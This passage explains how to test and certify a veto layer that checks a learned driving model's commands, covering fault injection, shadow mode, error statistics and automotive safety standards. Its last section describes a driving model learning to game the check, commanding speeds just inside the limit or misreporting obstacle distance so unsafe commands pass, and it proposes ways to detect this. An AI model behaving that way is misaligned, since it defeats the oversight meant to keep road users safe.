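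Testing timing by replay also takes many repetitions. Moller and colleagues ran their supervisor three times on 10,000 recorded paths. The few slow checks occurred at random rather than on particular paths, so choosing more difficult traffic scenes would not have exposed them. The randomness suggests that the computer's memory or interruptions from other tasks caused them.

The next stage adds faults deliberately, in simulation and then with the real computers connected. The stopping-distance formula supplies the correct answers in advance:

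| Fault or change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Obstacle reading of 31.5 m, command to accelerate to 60 km/h | Refuse |
| Obstacle reading of 31.7 m, same command | Permit |
| Readings arrive 0.5 s late, command to hold 50 km/h | Refuse |
| Lidar repeats an old scan under a new time stamp | Detect the repetition and treat the reading as missing |
| Obstacle deleted from the driving model's list only | Refuse, using the separate detector |
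| Veto layer's own process stops | Brake |

The first two rows test whether the limit is where the designer put it, because tests with obvious dangers would pass even if it were several metres off. Engineers should also combine faults. A bad command alone tests the layer's arithmetic, but adding a missing obstacle tests whether the layer and the model share a blind spot. The faults must cover every kind of limit, because collision checks could not detect the mission faults that Tsai and Hariri planted.

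In silent operation, often called shadow mode, the layer runs in a real car and records its decisions but cannot act on them. A human or an already approved system drives. This gives the best estimate of false refusals, because the traffic, weather and sensor errors are real. It reveals little about missed hazards, since a competent driver rarely creates hazards for the layer to catch. At the rates in the base-rate example, 3,000 hours would produce 1,080 false refusals and three warranted ones, which someone would have to tell apart.

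Silent operation can't test the fallback either. Any refusals after the first in an episode also provide little information, because the car has continued along a path that an active layer would have prevented, so developers should count only the first.

Only then should the layer control a car, first on a closed track with soft targets, then on the road at low speed with a trained safety driver. The developer needs to write down beforehand which results will stop the test. Otherwise, each bad result will look like an exception that the next software update can fix. A new driving model should go back through the earlier stages, because it may make kinds of errors that the layer has never had to handle.

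### Measuring four kinds of result

Suppose a test contains 200 unsafe commands and 10,000 safe ones:

| Measure | Definition | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Share of unsafe commands that the layer lets through | 10 of 200, or 5% |
| False refusals | Share of safe commands that the layer refuses | 20 of 10,000, or 0.2% |
| Reaction time | Time from the sensor measurement to the brakes taking effect, both typical and slowest | 0.35 s typical, 0.9 s slowest; 184 of 190 correct refusals came in time |
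| Successful fallback | Share of timely, correct refusals after which the car avoids the hazard without causing another | 175 of 184, or 95% |

The car avoided harm in only 175 of 200 cases, or 87.5%, although each figure looks respectable on its own. A report that gave only the 95% catch rate would omit six late refusals and nine failed fallbacks.

Or's measures also distinguish between refusing a command and refusing it in time, but they need two corrections before use. First, "fallback" should count as an intervention. Or lists it as a possible decision but leaves it out of the intervention count, so a layer that always switched to a trusted controller would score zero for interventions. Second, the worst violation should appear beside the average size of the remaining violations. That average covers all commands and limits, so with 1,000 commands and six limits, one severe violation would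 barely change it.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) treat missed collisions as the main safety measure. They report how often the robot resorts to a fallback alongside the collision rate, so that a robot can't score well just by constantly stopping. The researchers work for a robotics company and tested their method on simulated robots. They report that it cut the share of missed collisions from 21% to 14% "at matched recall". This is puzzling because recall normally means the share of collisions detected, so two systems with equal recall would miss the same share.

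Tests need to check reaction times against a deadline as well as report the average. Moller and colleagues cite a benchmark that allows an automated vehicle at most 100 ms to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m. The developer must state whether such a figure includes brake delay, because the brakes alone take 300 ms in the running example.

### What 3,000 hours without a false refusal can show

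If false refusals occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3.0}{3{,}000\ \text{h}} = 0.001\ \text{per hour}$$

A 3,000-hour run with no false refusals supports a rate below about one per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, there would be a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one false refusal in that time. One false refusal during the run raises the limit to 1.6 per 1,000 hours, and two raise it to 2.1.

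A fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day could collect 3,000 hours in three days, but they might be three dry days in one city. The result applies only to the software version tested and to conditions like those in the test. A team can also mislead itself by restarting the count after every false refusal until it gets a clean run. A layer that averages one false refusal per 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of passing a single 3,000-hour test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts.

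The 3,000 hours provide much weaker evidence about missed hazards. If the model proposes an unsafe command once per 1,000 hours, the layer will face about three in that time. Catching all three supports only a catch rate above 37%, because a layer that caught 37% of unsafe commands would have a 5% chance of the same result. The ceiling used earlier, 0.1 missed hazards per 1,000 hours, requires a catch rate of at least 90%. Supporting that rate takes 29 catches in a row, and supporting 99% takes 299, or about 299,000 hours of driving.

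Engineers can generate 299 unsafe commands in an afternoon by injecting faults. The statistics then hold only if the injected faults resemble those the model will produce, and nobody can be sure of that for a new model. Silent operation helps by collecting real unsafe commands that engineers can copy and vary.

### What the safety standards ask

Four documents matter most for a veto layer, and they deal with different dangers:

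| Document | Danger it addresses | What it means for a veto layer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A crashed process or corrupted message must not let an unsafe command through |
| ISO 21448 | Equipment that works as designed but misjudges the situation | The developer must look for conditions such as smoke or steel plates that cause missed hazards or false refusals, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
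| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in AI components | Any learned part needs suitable training and test data, and monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 | Gaps in the safety argument for the whole autonomous vehicle | The company must argue in writing that the layer is good enough, with evidence and measurements from real use |

ISO 26262 assigns each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could control it. Current methods cannot prove that a large learned model meets level D, but the standard lets a developer split a requirement between two independent components. If a supervisor can meet the requirement alone and is built to level D, the planner can be built to a lower level or under ordinary quality management.

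Moller and colleagues trace this use of a supervisor to autonomous racing, where Tim Stahl and colleagues proposed a formally verified monitor, built to level D, for an uncertified planner. Moller and colleagues add that developers increasingly see this approach as a cheaper alternative to duplicating all the driving software. The argument is sound in principle for the stopping-distance limit, because a few lines of arithmetic and a brake command are much easier to build to level D than a planner.

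The supervisor has to get its information independently of the main software, as well as run separately from it. The supervisor that Moller and colleagues are building will take its list of obstacles from the main software, so an obstacle missing from that list would cause both components to fail, and separating them would no longer be justified.

A false refusal can cause a rear-end crash, so the developer has to set an integrity level for preventing unneeded hard braking, in addition to building the layer to prevent missed hazards.

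The model's error rate still matters even if the model is assigned a lower safety level. Suppose the veto layer misses 1% of unsafe commands. If the model proposes one unsafe command every 1,000 hours, one gets through every 100,000 hours on average. If a cheaper model proposes one every ten hours, one gets through every 1,000 hours, even though the layer's certificate is the same.

Moller and colleagues also criticise ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 more generally, because both assume that a design is traceable and behaves predictably, which is often untrue of a learned planner. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 as a publicly available specification rather than a full ISO standard, addresses part of that problem. Under it, developers have little to prove about a veto layer with fixed rules, but they would have to justify the data used for a learned layer such as Waymo's, as they do for the driving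 model.

UL 4600 is the most flexible of the four because it sets no pass mark for driving performance. A company could claim that its layer catches at least 90% of unsafe commands, cite the fault tests, and name the measurement from the refusal log that would disprove the claim. This flexibility is also a weakness because a company chooses its own claims, so the value of the document depends heavily on an assessor independent enough to reject them.

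### Training on refusal logs

A refusal log can be used to train the driving model, but careless use can make the model worse. The log is attractive as training data because it collects the situations that the model handles badly. Zhong and colleagues' robots, for example, save everything they observed before asking a human for help, partly to enlarge the training set.

The simplest mistake is to store the refused command with the outcome of the fallback. In the running example, the training data would then show a command to accelerate to 60 km/h followed by a safe stop. The model could learn that accelerating towards obstacles leads to a safe stop, and would then rely on the veto layer to prevent collisions. Each training example must therefore record the proposed command separately from the command the car carried out, and count the refusal as a failure even though nobody was hurt.

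Penalising every refusal creates a different problem, because the model can avoid the penalty without driving more safely. With a distance reading of 30 m, it could learn to command 58 km/h, the highest speed that passes, when it ought to brake. If the layer uses the model's own estimate of the obstacle's distance, training could also favour a model that reports 32 m, at which 60 km/h passes. Training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty, so this can happen without any intention to deceive.

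Training a driving model on false refusals can hide a sensor fault. Suppose a metal sign produces a false echo, and the veto layer brakes for it every day. A model trained on those refusals will learn to brake at the sign by itself. The refusals will disappear from the log, but the car will still brake for no reason, and the error will be harder to find because the model has learned it. Nearly all refusals can be false, so a model trained on an unsorted log would mostly learn to avoid hazards that don't exist. People need to label refusals as warranted, false or unclear before anyone trains on them.

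Wang and colleagues warn that errors can persist through feedback and model updates. A learned veto layer trained on the same log as the driving model will lose some of its independence with every update. The veto layer and the driving model should have separate training data, and the layer's limits should stay fixed while the model trains.

A falling refusal rate is weak evidence that a model has improved. Before each release, developers should run the model in simulation with the veto layer switched off and count its unsafe commands on cases not used in training, taking distances from the simulator rather than the model. They should also plot how much clearance the approved commands leave. If refusals fall while unsafe commands stay level, or if approved commands start to cluster just inside the limit, the model has learned to pass the check but not to drive better.
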